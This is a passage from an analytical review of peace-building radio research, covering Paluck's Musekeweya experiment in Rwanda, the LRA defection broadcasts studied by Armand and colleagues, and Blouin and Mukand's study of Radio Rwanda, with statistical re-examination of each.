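| F (survivors) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Total, A to F | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 2, 14 |
| G (prisons) | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

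Across Paluck's six pairs of groups, the reconciliation groups voiced seven dissenting opinions and the health groups voiced one. The totals for cooperative comments were also seven and one. Paluck reports p < 0.05 for each measure and p < 0.02 for the two jointly.

A recalculation from her counts, which does not appear in either article, gives weaker results for the separate measures. It uses a sign test, the simplest exact method, which treats each pair as a coin toss and leaves out ties. Only four pairs differ in dissenting opinions, and all four favour the programme. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so the two-sided p-value is 0.125. Cooperative comments also differ in four pairs and give the same p-value, so neither measure is significant on its own.

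Paluck used a different method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the differences. She reports a test statistic of 2.3, but recomputing the test from her counts gives 1.95 and a p-value of 0.051. A test that ignores the pairing gives 2.3. Both tests rely on an approximation that is rough for so few pairs.

The evidence is stronger when the two counts are combined, because the reconciliation group then comes out ahead in all six pairs. That would happen by chance once in 64 tries, or once in 32 if a result in either direction counts. The one-sided probability, 0.016, agrees with Paluck's joint p-value. With the prisons included, the reconciliation group leads in all seven pairs, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016.

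Adding two counts together is only one of several possible analyses. The evaluation report on the first year instead combined the number of suggestions with the total number of comments, and also found a difference. This supports the result, but it also shows that the researchers had some freedom in choosing what to count.

The two groups also received the same cassettes, although only one had followed the story for a year. People may argue harder over a series they already love than over one they have never heard. The counts cover only what people said at the party, and nobody reports how the groups shared the stereo afterwards.

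### How much can a dozen communities show?

Two people from one village tend to answer more alike than two strangers do. They have the same local officials and the same harvests, and in this experiment they had also spent a year listening together. Forty villagers therefore provide less information than forty people from all over the country. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

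design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and the intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between communities rather than within them. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independently sampled people who would provide as much information.

With groups of 40, even a small correlation (*ρ*) between the answers of people in the same group matters. If *ρ* is 0.01, the design effect is 1.39, and Paluck's 480 participants provide about as much information as 345 independently sampled people. If *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 2.95 and the equivalent sample is about 163. If everybody in a village gave the same answer, *ρ* would be 1 and the equivalent sample would be 12.

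Paluck corrected her standard errors, which measure the uncertainty around each estimate, for this resemblance and found that the correction made little difference because the correlation, *ρ*, was low. She also writes that her method raised the effective number of observations from 12 to 480, but that could be true only if *ρ* were zero. Paluck and Green say more cautiously that their effective number is below 556. The usual correction also tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only about a dozen groups.

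Some p-values in Paluck's table don't match the standard errors printed beside them. For talking about painful experiences, an effect of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.03 would normally give a p-value far below 0.001, but the table has 0.04. Paluck doesn't explain the difference. Most of the mismatched p-values are higher than the standard errors imply, so they make the programme's effects look less certain.

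Paluck and Green publish average scores for each site, which allow a simpler check that treats every community as a single observation. In all seven pairs, the reconciliation group was more willing than the health group to speak up. The difference was only 0.02 points on the four-point scale in the north-west, but 0.87 in the prisons. If the programme had no effect, all seven differences would go in the same direction only once in 64 tries (p = 0.016). This calculation is also not in the article, but Paluck and Green's own site-level analysis is significant too. The change in the norm about dissent therefore does not depend on treating neighbours as independent observations.

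The results for trust, talking about trauma and empathy are less secure. Paluck and Green propose a stricter significance threshold of 0.0063 because some results will look significant by chance when researchers test many outcomes. Their finding on dissent meets that threshold. In Paluck's table, the three results with a p-value of 0.04 would fail, and the marriage result, at 0.01, would narrowly miss.

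### Were these really perceived norms?

The interviews measured each norm with a single statement. Staub and Pearlman, the programme's psychologists, questioned the measures in a published commentary. They had a stake in the results because they had based the programme on the idea that people who understand how violence develops are better able to resist it.

Paluck replied in *What's in a Norm?* (2009) that answers to the disputed statements correlated with how people perceived public opinion and with public behaviour, but not with private behaviour. One would expect this pattern if the statements measured norms. She also agreed that the measures needed more testing. Bilali acknowledges that there is no evidence for the mechanism the designers first had in mind.

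Still, the statements on which listeners' answers changed are mostly about how one ought to behave: whether to speak up, to talk about painful experiences, or to tell one's children whom to marry. Answers did not change on the statement about mistrust in the community, which most plainly describes how other people behave. So the interviews are better evidence that listeners changed their minds about proper conduct than that they came to see their neighbours differently.

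### Listening together

Paluck thinks the effect cannot be separated from listening in a group. A woman listening alone at home when a character defies a village leader learns that somebody wrote such a scene. If she hears it among 35 neighbours and they cheer, she also learns that they approve, and that each of them has seen the others approve. The next time she wants to object to something, she has reason to expect support.

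The assistants noted that listeners cried out when a character was beaten, clapped when the lovers met again and called to the girl to hold on. When a character said at the end of one episode that people must tolerate and respect each other's ideas, a man shouted, "We should repeat those words!" and a discussion began. After the broadcast, people spent on average 63% of their remaining time together talking about the programme. They nicknamed pretty girls after the heroine and people accused of killing after the villain.

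These notes make the explanation plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the health groups also listened together and talked just as much. To measure the effect of listening in a group, Paluck would have needed some people to hear *Musekeweya* alone. She also couldn't tell whether changed norms led people to speak up or hearing others speak up changed the norms, and she suspects both happened. She later tested the effect of encouraging discussion, using a radio talk show in DR Congo.

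*Stifled by Stigma*, an experiment in rural Ethiopia, isolates part of the mechanism. Over 90% of the men in the study personally accepted that men could look after children or do housework, but many thought their peers disapproved, and almost none did any. The researchers held an hour-long session in which the men learned what their peers thought, and that those peers were learning it too. Afterwards the men did more childcare and laundry than a control group. The experiment shows how people can change their behaviour without changing their own views, though housework is far less dangerous than defying a militia.

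The role of the group also limits what the experiment can show about ordinary broadcasting. Paluck's participants heard four episodes in a row with about 35 others, with free drinks and researchers present. Most Rwandans who follow *Musekeweya* hear one episode a week. Many of them also listen with other people, since only 53% of the participants owned a radio and 83% of the rest listened with family or neighbours. But people learn much less about what their village thinks from listening with their family than from listening with 35 others.

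### Pleasing the researchers, or the government

Participants knew that the researchers were interested in La Benevolencija's programmes, and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Paluck and Green reply that people eager to please would also have endorsed the programme's teaching about violence and trauma and claimed to be willing to share a beer with people from other groups, but participants did neither. Participants also believed that the research was over by the time of the goodbye party.

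This reply is convincing for the interviews, but less so for the group discussions. Researchers had visited each group for a year, bringing a drama about speaking one's mind, and the group might have learned that open argument was welcome while the researchers were around. The researchers were still in the room when the groups discussed the stereo. A test without them, for instance at a meeting called by a local official, would have shown whether people had become bolder in general or only around the researchers.

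Government pressure is harder to dismiss because it affected everyone in the study. The authorities restrict talk about ethnicity and gather villagers to hear official policies. Participants in both conditions used official phrases in about 8% of their role-play comments, often to justify opposite decisions. Agreement with statements about peace and reconciliation may therefore have been high in both groups partly because people knew what they were supposed to say. This pressure could hide a change in beliefs, but it cannot easily explain why the reconciliation groups were more willing to admit publicly that their community lacked trust.

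The government also said that it wanted open debate to replace "the culture of passive obedience", but in practice how freely people spoke depended on how the authorities saw them. The two communities in the north-west, once the stronghold of Hutu extremism, lived under close surveillance. Neither voiced any dissent about the stereo, and they hardly differed on the norm about speaking up. But the community that had heard *Musekeweya* was more open about mistrust and offered more local help in the role-plays. With only two communities, this pattern could be chance, but the programme seems to have encouraged cooperation there without encouraging speech that might get people into trouble.

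Bilali reports that in the third year listeners most often described the programme's aim as "unity and reconciliation", the government's slogan, although the great majority knew that La Benevolencija produced the programme. The link to the government may have made some listeners more willing to accept the message and others more suspicious of it.

### After the first year

When Paluck's team repeated the survey a year later, the two groups gave similar answers. Paluck and Green had expected this, because the health groups had by then received cassettes of the programme. The health groups might have caught up with the reconciliation groups, or the reconciliation groups might have slipped back, so comparing them could no longer show whether the effect had lasted. Paluck and Green wondered how long a new norm of open dissent could survive under a government that restricts speech, and in the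 programme's fifth year they still described its long-term effects as unknown.

Most Rwandans had heard *Musekeweya*, so later researchers had difficulty finding an untreated control group. *Priming Effects of a Reconciliation Radio Drama on Historical Perspective Taking*, by Bilali and Vollhardt, worked around this with a recorded questionnaire given to 842 Rwandans. Some heard the questions in the voice of a main character from the drama, and the others heard an unknown actor. People who heard the familiar voice expressed less mistrust of the other group and were less likely to claim that their own side had suffered most. They were also less likely to insist that their version of the conflict was the only true one, which is closer to a change of belief than anything in Paluck's interviews.

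But the familiar voice may only have reminded people of the attitude they associated with the programme, and they may have dropped it by the evening. The study shows how a reminder of *Musekeweya* affects people's answers, but provides little evidence of how years of listening have affected their views. Tanganika's *The role of "Musekeweya", an entertainment-education radio soap opera* relied on letters listeners sent to the programme and its characters. These letters show how involved some listeners became, but they come from the programme's keenest followers.

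None of these studies measured violence, though some of Paluck's later work came closer to measuring conflict. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she and her colleagues found in a study of 56 middle schools in New Jersey that working with selected pupils could spread new norms through a school and reduce conflict and disciplinary problems. However, conflict between pupils is far less serious than ethnic massacre, and nobody in the schools risked their life by speaking up.

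Some of the changes in Rwanda might not protect people. Paluck and Green warn that communities that act together without dissent can also commit collective violence, and they find it encouraging that *Musekeweya* promoted both cooperation and dissent. It is less clear whether trust protects people. A study of local violence in Rwanda and Burundi by Bhavnani and Backer, cited by Bilali, found that high trust in a community predicted more intense episodes of killing. They reasoned that people who trusted their neighbours had misjudged the danger and failed to flee.

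## The broadcasts that urged LRA fighters to come home: defections and deaths

Paluck could watch villagers discuss a stereo, but she could not test whether the soap opera made them less likely to join in violence. Armand and colleagues could test whether radio reduced violence because they had eight years of records of killings, raids and escapes across the LRA's territory. Their 2018 draft and 2020 final article both conclude that the broadcasts brought people home and saved lives, but the final article's estimate of deaths prevented is about half the draft's.

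### What the fighters heard

A typical station in the campaign aired about 80 minutes of messages a day. Station managers reported spending an average of 55 minutes on personal appeals, such as interviews with former fighters and messages from families, and 10 minutes on practical instructions on how to surrender.

Armand and colleagues reprint two appeals from an archive kept by The Voice Project. In one, Pauline Achan, who chaired a village council in northern Uganda, spoke to the children from her area who were still with the LRA. Some people claimed everyone heard on the radio was dead, so she told the children she was speaking from home, in Odek. She mentioned a man who had spent eight years in the bush and was now farming alongside his neighbours. Then she addressed Joseph Kony as his cousin and asked him to come home too, because she was sure he had also been abducted.

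The other speaker, Opio, had been a fighter. He gave the name he had used in the bush and listed men he had lived with there. He said that the LRA had forced him to kill and that its fighters tied up wounds with banana leaves, whereas there were health services at home. When he returned, he said, he went first to a reception centre in Gulu and then to his parents, who were overjoyed to see him.

The practical messages mostly gave instructions. One former member told a commander to look after his soldiers, keep them from committing crimes and lead them to the Ugandan army or to the United Nations at Duru or Gilima. He also reassured the commander that nothing bad happened to people there.

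### Information or attachment

Messages like these could work in two ways. They could change what a fighter believes about leaving, for example by convincing him that soldiers will not shoot him when he surrenders. They could also make him care more about going home, even if he learns nothing new. A simple inequality shows the difference. Suppose that a fighter leaves if

*p* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *C* > *S*

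Here *p* is the fighter's estimate of his chance of getting home safely, *H* is how much he values being home, *C* is how bad it would be to get caught, and *S* is how much he values staying. If *H* is 10, *C* is 20, *S* is 0 and he thinks his chance is 50%, the left side is −5 and he stays. A message that raises his estimate to 70% brings the left side to +1, and he leaves. But he would also leave if his estimate stayed at 50% and his mother's voice raised *H* from 10 to 25.

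Information may have mattered more. Lancaster and Cakaj (2013) drew on interviews with 22 former fighters and abductees for *Loosening Kony's Grip*, a report for The Resolve, a group campaigning against the LRA. They concluded that most people in the LRA already wanted to leave but were held back by the risk of punishment, long journeys through unfamiliar country, and the fear that villagers or soldiers would attack them when they arrived. Someone in that position needs directions and a credible promise of safety more than a reason to miss home. Lancaster and Cakaj therefore urged broadcasters to include more practical information on how to escape.

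People involved in the campaign also disagreed about which information helped. Ross, in *A Note on Defection Messaging*, reported that two researchers doubted whether news of Uganda's amnesty was encouraging anyone to leave. Lisa Dougan of Invisible Children replied that several recent returnees had mentioned the broadcasts, though not necessarily the amnesty. Some seemed mainly to want to know there was a place where Congolese soldiers, Central African soldiers and local people would not hurt them.

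Armand and colleagues could not separate the effect of personal appeals from that of practical instructions, because stations that broadcast a lot of one also broadcast a lot of the other (the correlation was 0.96). When they measured the two separately, each appeared to reduce deaths by almost the same amount. When they put both into the same calculation, neither had a statistically significant effect on its own, although the two together did.

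### Why the evidence starts in 2008

Most returnees came home before the period the study covers, 2008 to 2015. More than 27,000 former combatants have returned under Uganda's amnesty of 2000, according to figures that Armand and colleagues cite, and their own data contain 2,073 returnees. The earlier broadcasts also have the greater reputation. Mutesi, writing in a Ugandan university newspaper, credits the voice of Mega FM's presenter, not military victory, with bringing peace to the north.

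No one can test that claim with the same method, because the records of what those stations broadcast are too patchy. The peace talks are another problem, because the 2006 ceasefire stopped the appeals and also reduced the fighting. A simple comparison over time would therefore find less violence after the appeals stopped, and might suggest that they had increased it.

The broadcasts became easier to study after 2008, because the LRA Crisis Tracker, a database of incidents involving the group, began that year and stations joined the campaign at different times, mainly from 2010. Nineteen stations with 21 antennas broadcast messages between 2008 and 2015. By then, nearly all of the violence was taking place outside Uganda.

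### From minutes of radio to deaths

The 14 km squares numbered 7,575, and eight years of data on each gave the researchers 60,600 observations. They chose squares over administrative districts because the violence itself may influence where governments draw boundaries. For every square and year they calculated the intensity of messages:

*m* = (*c*₁ × *h*₁) + (*c*₂ × *h*₂) + …

Each term stands for one station, where *c* is the share of the square that its signal reaches and *h* is the daily time it gives to messages. If one station reaches half of a square with 60 minutes of messages a day and another reaches all of it with 20 minutes, the intensity is 30 + 20 = 50 minutes.

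They then estimated an equation of this form:

log(*y* + 1) = *α* × *m* + controls + square effect + region-and-year effect + error

Here *y* is the number of deaths, returnees or incidents in a square in a given year, and *α* measures the effect of the messages. The square effect, which economists call a fixed effect, gives each square its own baseline, so a square that is dangerous every year does not distort *α*. The region-and-year effect removes the influence of events, such as a coup or an army offensive, that made a particular year better or worse throughout one of eight large regions.

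Antennas might still have gone up in places where the LRA was already about to weaken. The researchers therefore controlled for each square's distance from the nearest active antenna and its median distance from all of them, and let the effect of distance vary with how rugged the ground was. The remaining differences in reception are mostly due to hills. The researchers also controlled for rainfall, temperature, drought and crop prices.

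Hills determine whether a signal arrives, but station managers decided how many minutes to broadcast, possibly in response to events nearby. Reassuringly, Armand and colleagues got a similar result when they ignored the minutes and used only the share of each square with a signal. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced their measure of deaths by about 10%.

### Deaths fell and returns rose, but so did looting

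The detailed results in the 2018 draft are for an increase of about 19 minutes of messages a day across a whole square. The table also gives the researchers' estimate of what would have happened between 2008 and 2015 with no messages. The last column gives the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty.

| Outcome | Effect of 19 more minutes a day | Recorded, 2008–2015 | Estimate without messages | Standard deviation |
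|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to the LRA | −2.7% | 3,137 | 5,376 | 898 |
| Returnees | +0.9% | 2,073 | 1,553 | 273 |
| Attacks on civilians | −1.0% | 989 | 1,139 | 184 |
| Clashes with security forces | −0.6% | 501 | 554 | 89 |
| Looting | +1.6% | 1,158 | 627 | 174 |
| People abducted | −0.5% (not significant) | – | – | – |

Small amounts of messaging made almost no difference. Where fighters could hear more than an hour of messages a day, there were 14.7% fewer deaths, 6.0% more returnees and 9.7% more looting than in squares without messages. Several stations with overlapping signals may therefore achieve much more than one station that fits in a few minutes of messages between other programmes.

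The percentages are only approximate. Most squares had no deaths in most years, and the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. A fall from one death to none therefore changes the measure about 70 times as much as a fall from 101 deaths to 100, so an effect of −2.7% does not mean that the death toll was 2.7% lower. Larger grid squares also gave larger estimates, though in the same direction.

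Several tests suggest that the messages themselves made the difference. News, sermons and entertainment on the same stations had no effect on the conflict, so having something to listen to was not enough to calm fighters. The researchers also calculated how far each signal would have travelled over flat ground. This predicted reach had no significant effect once they accounted for the messages that actually arrived, as expected if hills created the differences in reception.

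The researchers also placed imaginary stations at random locations 250 times, keeping the real dates and broadcasting hours. In 90% of these trials, the apparent effect on deaths was between −0.5% and +0.3%, compared with −2.7% for the real stations. The general fall in violence as the campaign grew therefore cannot explain the result, because the imaginary stations expanded at the same time.

### How many deaths did the messages prevent?

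The 2018 draft estimated that radio prevented 2,222 to 2,586 deaths, depending on the database, and attributed 520 of the 2,073 returnees to it. *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the final article, gives much lower figures of about 1,151 deaths prevented and 297 returnees. By these later figures, radio accounted for about one in seven returnees.

The summary doesn't explain the change. The basic estimates seem to have changed little, since the total number of returnees is the same as in the draft and an extra 20 minutes a day still reduces attacks and clashes by 1%. The difference more likely comes from how the researchers turned those estimates into totals. For the draft, they fitted a curve relating minutes of messages to deaths, then used it to predict how many people would have died in each square with no messages. Small changes in such a curve can change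 the total a lot, especially in the few squares with very intense messaging.

The draft's total was also very uncertain. Its estimate of 2,239 deaths prevented, from the Crisis Tracker, is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and the final figure of 1,151 is only 1.2 standard deviations lower. The estimate for returnees is 1.9 standard deviations from zero. The estimated reductions in attacks and clashes are less than one standard deviation from zero, so the draft gives no reliable total for either, even though the effect per minute was statistically significant.

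A rough calculation gives another reason to prefer the lower figure. Each observation in the data covers one square in one year, and messages reached only 9% of them, about 5,500. Deaths count as prevented only where there were messages, so a total of 2,239 would mean that radio prevented about 0.4 deaths per square per year there, eight times the average number recorded per square across the whole area. The lower figure implies about 0.2, which is still four times the average. Neither figure is impossible, because stations did serve some of the most dangerous places, but the evidence that the messages reduced deaths is much firmer than any estimate of how many. Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2021) have released the data and code for the final article, so other economists can check how the total changes under different assumptions.

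The broadcasts may also have moved some killings rather than prevented them, if LRA groups avoided areas with a strong signal and killed people elsewhere. Armand and colleagues found no sign that killings moved nearby, since messages in the surrounding squares, up to about 55 km away, had no significant effect on deaths in a given square. But LRA groups could travel much further than that. If some did so to avoid the broadcasts, the researchers would have counted displaced killings as prevented ones. The extra deaths in places without a signal would also have made the places with one look better by comparison.

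### Did fewer people die because more people left?

Fighters who have gone home can no longer kill for the LRA. To estimate how much these returns reduced violence, the researchers used only the variation in returnees that the messages could explain. They found that a 13.7% rise in returnees reduced deaths by 19.4% and attacks on civilians by 4.3%.

This calculation assumes that messages reduce deaths only by bringing people home, which is doubtful. Clashes with soldiers fell where messages were stronger, but the extra returnees did not explain the fall. The messages may also have changed the behaviour of people who stayed, for example by making commanders more cautious. The result for deaths held when the researchers allowed these direct effects to make up as much as 15% of the total effect. If they were larger, the calculation could overstate how much the returns reduced deaths.

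The totals also suggest that something besides defections reduced deaths. Both versions of the article imply about four fewer deaths for every additional returnee, and many returnees had probably never killed anyone. The Crisis Tracker counts every adult or child who willingly escapes from captivity or from the ranks, so a child who escapes his captors counts as much as a commander who surrenders. It excludes people whom soldiers capture or the LRA releases. Lancaster and Cakaj estimated that in May 2013 the LRA had about 500 members, of whom only about 250 were combatants. Over the previous year and a half, at least 31 Ugandan fighters had left, roughly 15% of the core force. Most of the 2,073 returnees therefore cannot have been core Ugandan fighters.

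Ross observes that from 2011 some agencies called returnees "defectors", a change he connects with a wider militarisation of humanitarian work. The word makes an abducted teenager who escaped sound like a soldier who changed sides. It also makes it easier to overstate the military effect of the broadcasts.

### The people who came back

Nobody could record who in the LRA was listening, so Armand and colleagues commissioned a survey of 89 returnees in northern DR Congo, chosen at random from lists kept by local associations. The respondents had spent an average of 27 months with the LRA, rarely sleeping in the same place for more than two nights.

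Even so, 73% of the returnees had listened to the radio while with the group. About two thirds had heard the messages directly, and 72% of those had heard them at least once a week. Since 94% had heard other members discuss the broadcasts, a station could also reach people who had no radio, as RTLM had done. About 67% of the returnees said the messages had influenced their decision to go home.

Invisible Children (2014) reports that a higher share of returnees, 89%, found the messages influential. Neither percentage shows how many people left because of radio. Everyone surveyed had come back, so the figures leave out people who heard the same appeals and stayed. Returnees may also credit the broadcasts out of gratitude, or because a story about a mother's voice is easier to tell than one about hunger and fear. The researchers attribute only 297 of the 2,073 returns to radio, which suggests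 that many of those influenced by a message would have left anyway.

Invisible Children also credited its messages with a surge in returns in the summer of 2014, when almost 100 people came home, but the LRA had released some of them. Messages urging people to escape do not explain why a commander would release his captives, and the Crisis Tracker rightly records those who escaped separately from those who were released.

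The researchers found that stronger messages led to more departures of one or two people, but had no significant effect on departures of three or more. This makes sense in the LRA, where, according to the American Economic Association, any hint of disloyalty could mean death. Fighters could discuss a broadcast as news, but if they proposed acting on it, a comrade could report them and get them killed.

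There were exceptions. Ross, in *Bad News and Good News from CAR*, describes how 19 fighters surrendered together near Zemio, in the Central African Republic, in December 2013. Invisible Children said the fighters decided to surrender after hearing several radio programmes. A group of that size might have been able to protect itself on the way out, unlike a lone escapee.

People also did not always surrender where they heard the message. When the researchers analyzed each square together with its neighbors, messages in the neighboring squares predicted returns better than messages in the square itself, though only weakly. A fighter may hear an appeal in the forest and walk for days to reach a village where he can safely surrender.

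### Records kept by the campaigners

Invisible Children gathered part of the data on its own campaign through a network of two-way radios that villagers used to report attacks. The network was needed because news of attacks could travel slowly. In December 2009 the LRA killed more than 300 people in northern DR Congo over four days, and the Associated Press (2011) reported that the outside world did not learn of the massacre for three months.

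Armand and colleagues argue that more incidents are recorded where communications are good. If so, areas with strong radio signals will look too violent compared with other areas, and radio will have reduced deaths by more than the study estimates. That is a fair point about deaths, but if villages with good communications also report more escapes, the study will overstate how many people radio brought home. Better reporting could also explain part of the increase in looting.

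Two other databases also show fewer deaths. The 19 extra minutes of messages reduced deaths by 2.7% in the Crisis Tracker, 2.5% in the data of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, and 1.6% in the data of the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project. All three draw on news and aid agencies, so they may share some errors, but only the Crisis Tracker relies on the campaigners' own network. The other two don't record returnees or looting in enough detail for a similar check. The finding that fewer people died is therefore more secure than the finding that more people left the LRA, which was the campaign's aim.

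The focus on the LRA also leaves out other violence. In *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?*, Ross discusses the researcher Kristof Titeca's argument that the Crisis Tracker distracts from abuses by the Congolese army. Titeca cites a United Nations report that attributes 48% of incidents against civilians in 2011 to individual Congolese soldiers and 17% to the LRA. Across the study area, other conflicts killed about four times as many people as the LRA. The messages had almost no effect on those conflicts, so violence by other armed groups did not replace the LRA's, but the messages could protect people from only one of several dangers.

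### Soldiers, leaflets and quarrels

While the stations were expanding, the Ugandan army was hunting the LRA with help from American advisers. Lancaster and Cakaj credit the army with protecting larger towns, keeping LRA groups on the run, disrupting their communications and making it hard for them to survive. Fighters who were hungry and had lost contact with their commanders had good reasons to leave even if they never heard a broadcast.

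Armand and colleagues' comparison removes the effect of any military campaign that covered a whole region in a given year. Local patrols could bias the result only if soldiers tended to go where radio reception was good, and they had no obvious reason to. Adding a measure of army presence did not change the estimated effect of the messages. Incidents in which soldiers were the attackers were also less frequent where the messages were stronger. However, the measure of army presence counted soldiers only where they had taken part in a reported incident, so it would have missed patrols that nobody noticed. Military pressure did not produce the difference between squares, but it may have made fighters everywhere more willing to listen.

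The campaign also used leaflets, designated surrender sites and loudspeakers on helicopters. Lancaster and Cakaj note that most of this took place near the bases of foreign organisations, where there may also have been radio stations. A hill can block a radio signal, but leaflets fall on both sides of it, so leaflets should not create the same pattern as radio. But radio may have worked better because some fighters who heard an appeal had already picked up a leaflet showing where to go.

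Some of the most important departures had little to do with messages urging fighters to defect. Good Authority reports that seven fighters from Kony's inner circle left in May 2015, reportedly after trying to kill him. His closest bodyguard, Okot George "Odek", escaped in February 2016 after Kony had executed another veteran and threatened him with the same fate. By 2018 the LRA was down to 200 fighters or fewer. Radio, years of pursuit and Kony's treatment of his men all contributed to that decline.

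### Cotton and groundnuts

Crop prices also affected how well the messages worked. When the world price of cotton rose, deaths fell in cotton-growing areas and the messages became more effective. With a typical price rise, the reduction in deaths from 19 extra minutes of messages grew from about 3% to about 4%. When the price of groundnut oil rose, deaths increased in groundnut-growing areas and the reduction from the messages shrank to about 2%.

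Economists usually explain such patterns by what a fighter stands to gain: higher farm wages give him more reason to go home, while higher prices for goods that are easy to seize give him more reason to stay armed. The wage explanation fits cotton, which many small farmers grow and which needs a lot of labour. But farmers grow groundnuts in much the same way, so the theory does not explain why the two crops should have opposite effects. Perhaps the difference is that armed men can eat stolen groundnuts but have little use for stolen cotton in the forest. The American Economic Association notes that the researchers could not identify the reason.

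The choice of crops is another reason for caution. The researchers began with a longer list of crops and minerals and used LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps the variables that best predict an outcome, in this case deaths. It kept cotton and groundnuts. Some variables chosen this way may fit the data by chance, so another conflict would provide a better test. The effect of the messages does not depend on this choice, since it was almost the same without the price controls.

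### Raids for food, and fear among civilians

Looting increased more than anything else the researchers measured. According to the 2018 draft, there were 1,158 looting incidents, compared with an estimated 627 had there been no messages. Food accounted for much of the increase. A band that has lost members may no longer be able to hold territory or maintain its usual supplies, so it may rob villages to survive. Armand and colleagues could not rule out that the remaining commanders also used stolen goods to reward those who stayed, because theft of tools, clothes, weapons and money increased as well.

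They doubt that the LRA was taking revenge on villages for the broadcasts, because the looting did not become more violent. Looting in which somebody died did not increase, but their figures show small, statistically significant increases both in looting with injuries and in looting with abductions. The raiders may have abducted people to carry what they stole, which would fit a struggle for survival better than revenge. Either way, the broadcasts that reduced deaths overall also led to some villagers losing food and a few being injured or held captive for a time.

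The broadcasts also reached civilians who had never been part of the LRA. In a 2013 survey of Ezo and Tambura, two affected counties of South Sudan, 65% of households had heard messages aimed at the group. Only 33% owned a radio, but many people listened in shared spaces. Armand and colleagues report that Rigterink and Schomerus (2016), in *The Fear Factor Is a Main Thing*, found that such messages made civilians in South Sudan more anxious and more afraid of an LRA attack. The messages were meant to reassure fighters, but civilians who heard an appeal to come out of the nearby forest also learned that fighters might be there. Where attacks were a real danger, some of that fear may have helped people stay safe.

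## Other broadcasts meant to calm conflict: what worked, what failed and what backfired

*Musekeweya* changed listeners' views about proper conduct more than their views about the causes of violence, and fewer people died where LRA fighters could hear calls to come home. Researchers have also tested Rwandan state radio, a talk show and a drama in eastern DR Congo, and two programmes in Nigeria. None of these tests measured violence, so the finding on deaths still rests on the LRA study alone. Most of these other broadcasts improved how people saw and treated those on the other side, at least slightly, but the talk show had the opposite effect.

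### Radio Rwanda and the new national identity

After the genocide, the RPF government set out to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a single Rwandan one. It dropped ethnic terms from the census, rewrote school textbooks, required villagers to work together once a month on public projects, and used the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) tried to find out what the station had contributed. They hired an assistant to code more than 50 hours of Rwandan radio without telling him what the study was about. In that sample, Radio Rwanda was over five times as likely as private stations to speak well of national identity.

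Like Yanagizawa-Drott, the researchers used differences in radio reception caused by hills. The station had 27 transmitters, but many rural pockets still had poor reception. In 2013 and 2014 the researchers tested 438 farmers from 52 villages, 48% of whom lived where the signal was good. They compared villages within the same district and adjusted for distance to the transmitters and many other factors. In a later telephone survey of 154 participants, those in villages with reception were 40 percentage points more likely to listen to the station regularly.

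The Rwandan government does not let researchers ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi. Blouin and Mukand instead asked about sources of income, including a state fund for genocide survivors. The law reserves the fund for Tutsi, so eligibility revealed a participant's ethnicity.

The first test looked like a memory game. A researcher laid out photographs of eight men, four Hutu and four Tutsi, and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, participants earned 100 francs for each statement they matched to the right photograph. Someone who sorts people by ethnicity will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another. If participants guessed at random, about 43% of their errors would be within the same group, because three of the seven wrong photographs show a man of that group.

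Participants then chose five strangers from other villages as partners for a task, mostly by looking round the room. They also answered questions about trust and played a game in which one player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and could pass any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled that amount, and the stranger decided how much to give back. A dice roll determined whether the offer stayed private or was displayed on a poster.

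| Measure | Average without reception | Estimated difference with reception |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors within the same ethnic group | 86% | −13 points |
| Share of possible partners chosen from the other group | 42% | +16 points |
| Trust in "other communities" (1 to 4) | 2.92 | +0.25 |
| Trust in own community (1 to 4) | 3.17 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Private offer to the other ethnicity | 325 francs | +149 francs |
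| Private offer to the same ethnicity | 343 francs | +11 francs (not significant) |
| Public offer to the other ethnicity | 355 francs | −38 francs (not significant) |
| Public offer to the same ethnicity | 358 francs | −1 franc (not significant) |

Villagers with reception were more generous to the other group in private, but they were not more generous in general. One would expect this from a station that talks about national unity, and it would be hard to explain by, for example, greater wealth in places with good reception.

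"Erasing" overstates the memory result, though. With reception, the share of errors within the same ethnic group would still be about 73%, far above the 43% expected from guessing. Radio removed less than a third of the excess, and about a fifth when the analysis accounts for how many mistakes each person made.

The estimates also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The whole sample averaged 86% on the memory test, almost exactly the average in villages without reception, so villages with reception must have scored about the same. In the choice of partners, the published averages imply a gap of about 3 points before adjustment, compared with 16 after. Offers in the private game were lower in villages with reception until Blouin and Mukand accounted for district and distances. Some adjustment is necessary because governments don't place transmitters at random. But only 92 people played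 privately with a partner of the other ethnicity, and by a rough count the analysis of their offers used about 40 control variables, so the figure of 149 francs could easily be off by a fair amount.

Several checks support the direction of the result, if not its size. In three of the four tests, the estimated effect was largest around the signal strength at which the station becomes audible on a cheap radio. This check was less convincing for the survey question on trust, where even implausible signal cut-offs produced fairly large differences. Blouin and Mukand found no consistent pattern for the five other stations that reached more than one of their villages. Offers also had no apparent relationship to the signal from an imaginary station broadcasting from the ten highest peaks without a transmitter.

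Blouin and Mukand cannot isolate the effect of the government's propaganda from that of the station's other programs, including *Musekeweya*, because a village that could receive speeches about unity could also receive the soap opera. Some of the effect they attribute to propaganda may therefore come from the drama, or from the two together.

### Reconciliation or obedience?

Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic resentment. A law against "genocide ideology" covers vague offences such as "stirring up ill feelings", and the ruling party has informants in the villages. Anyone officials suspect of prejudice can lose access to cooperatives and public services, or go to jail. Critics cited by Blouin and Mukand, including Thomson and Ingelaere, argue that people merely act out reconciliation to avoid trouble.

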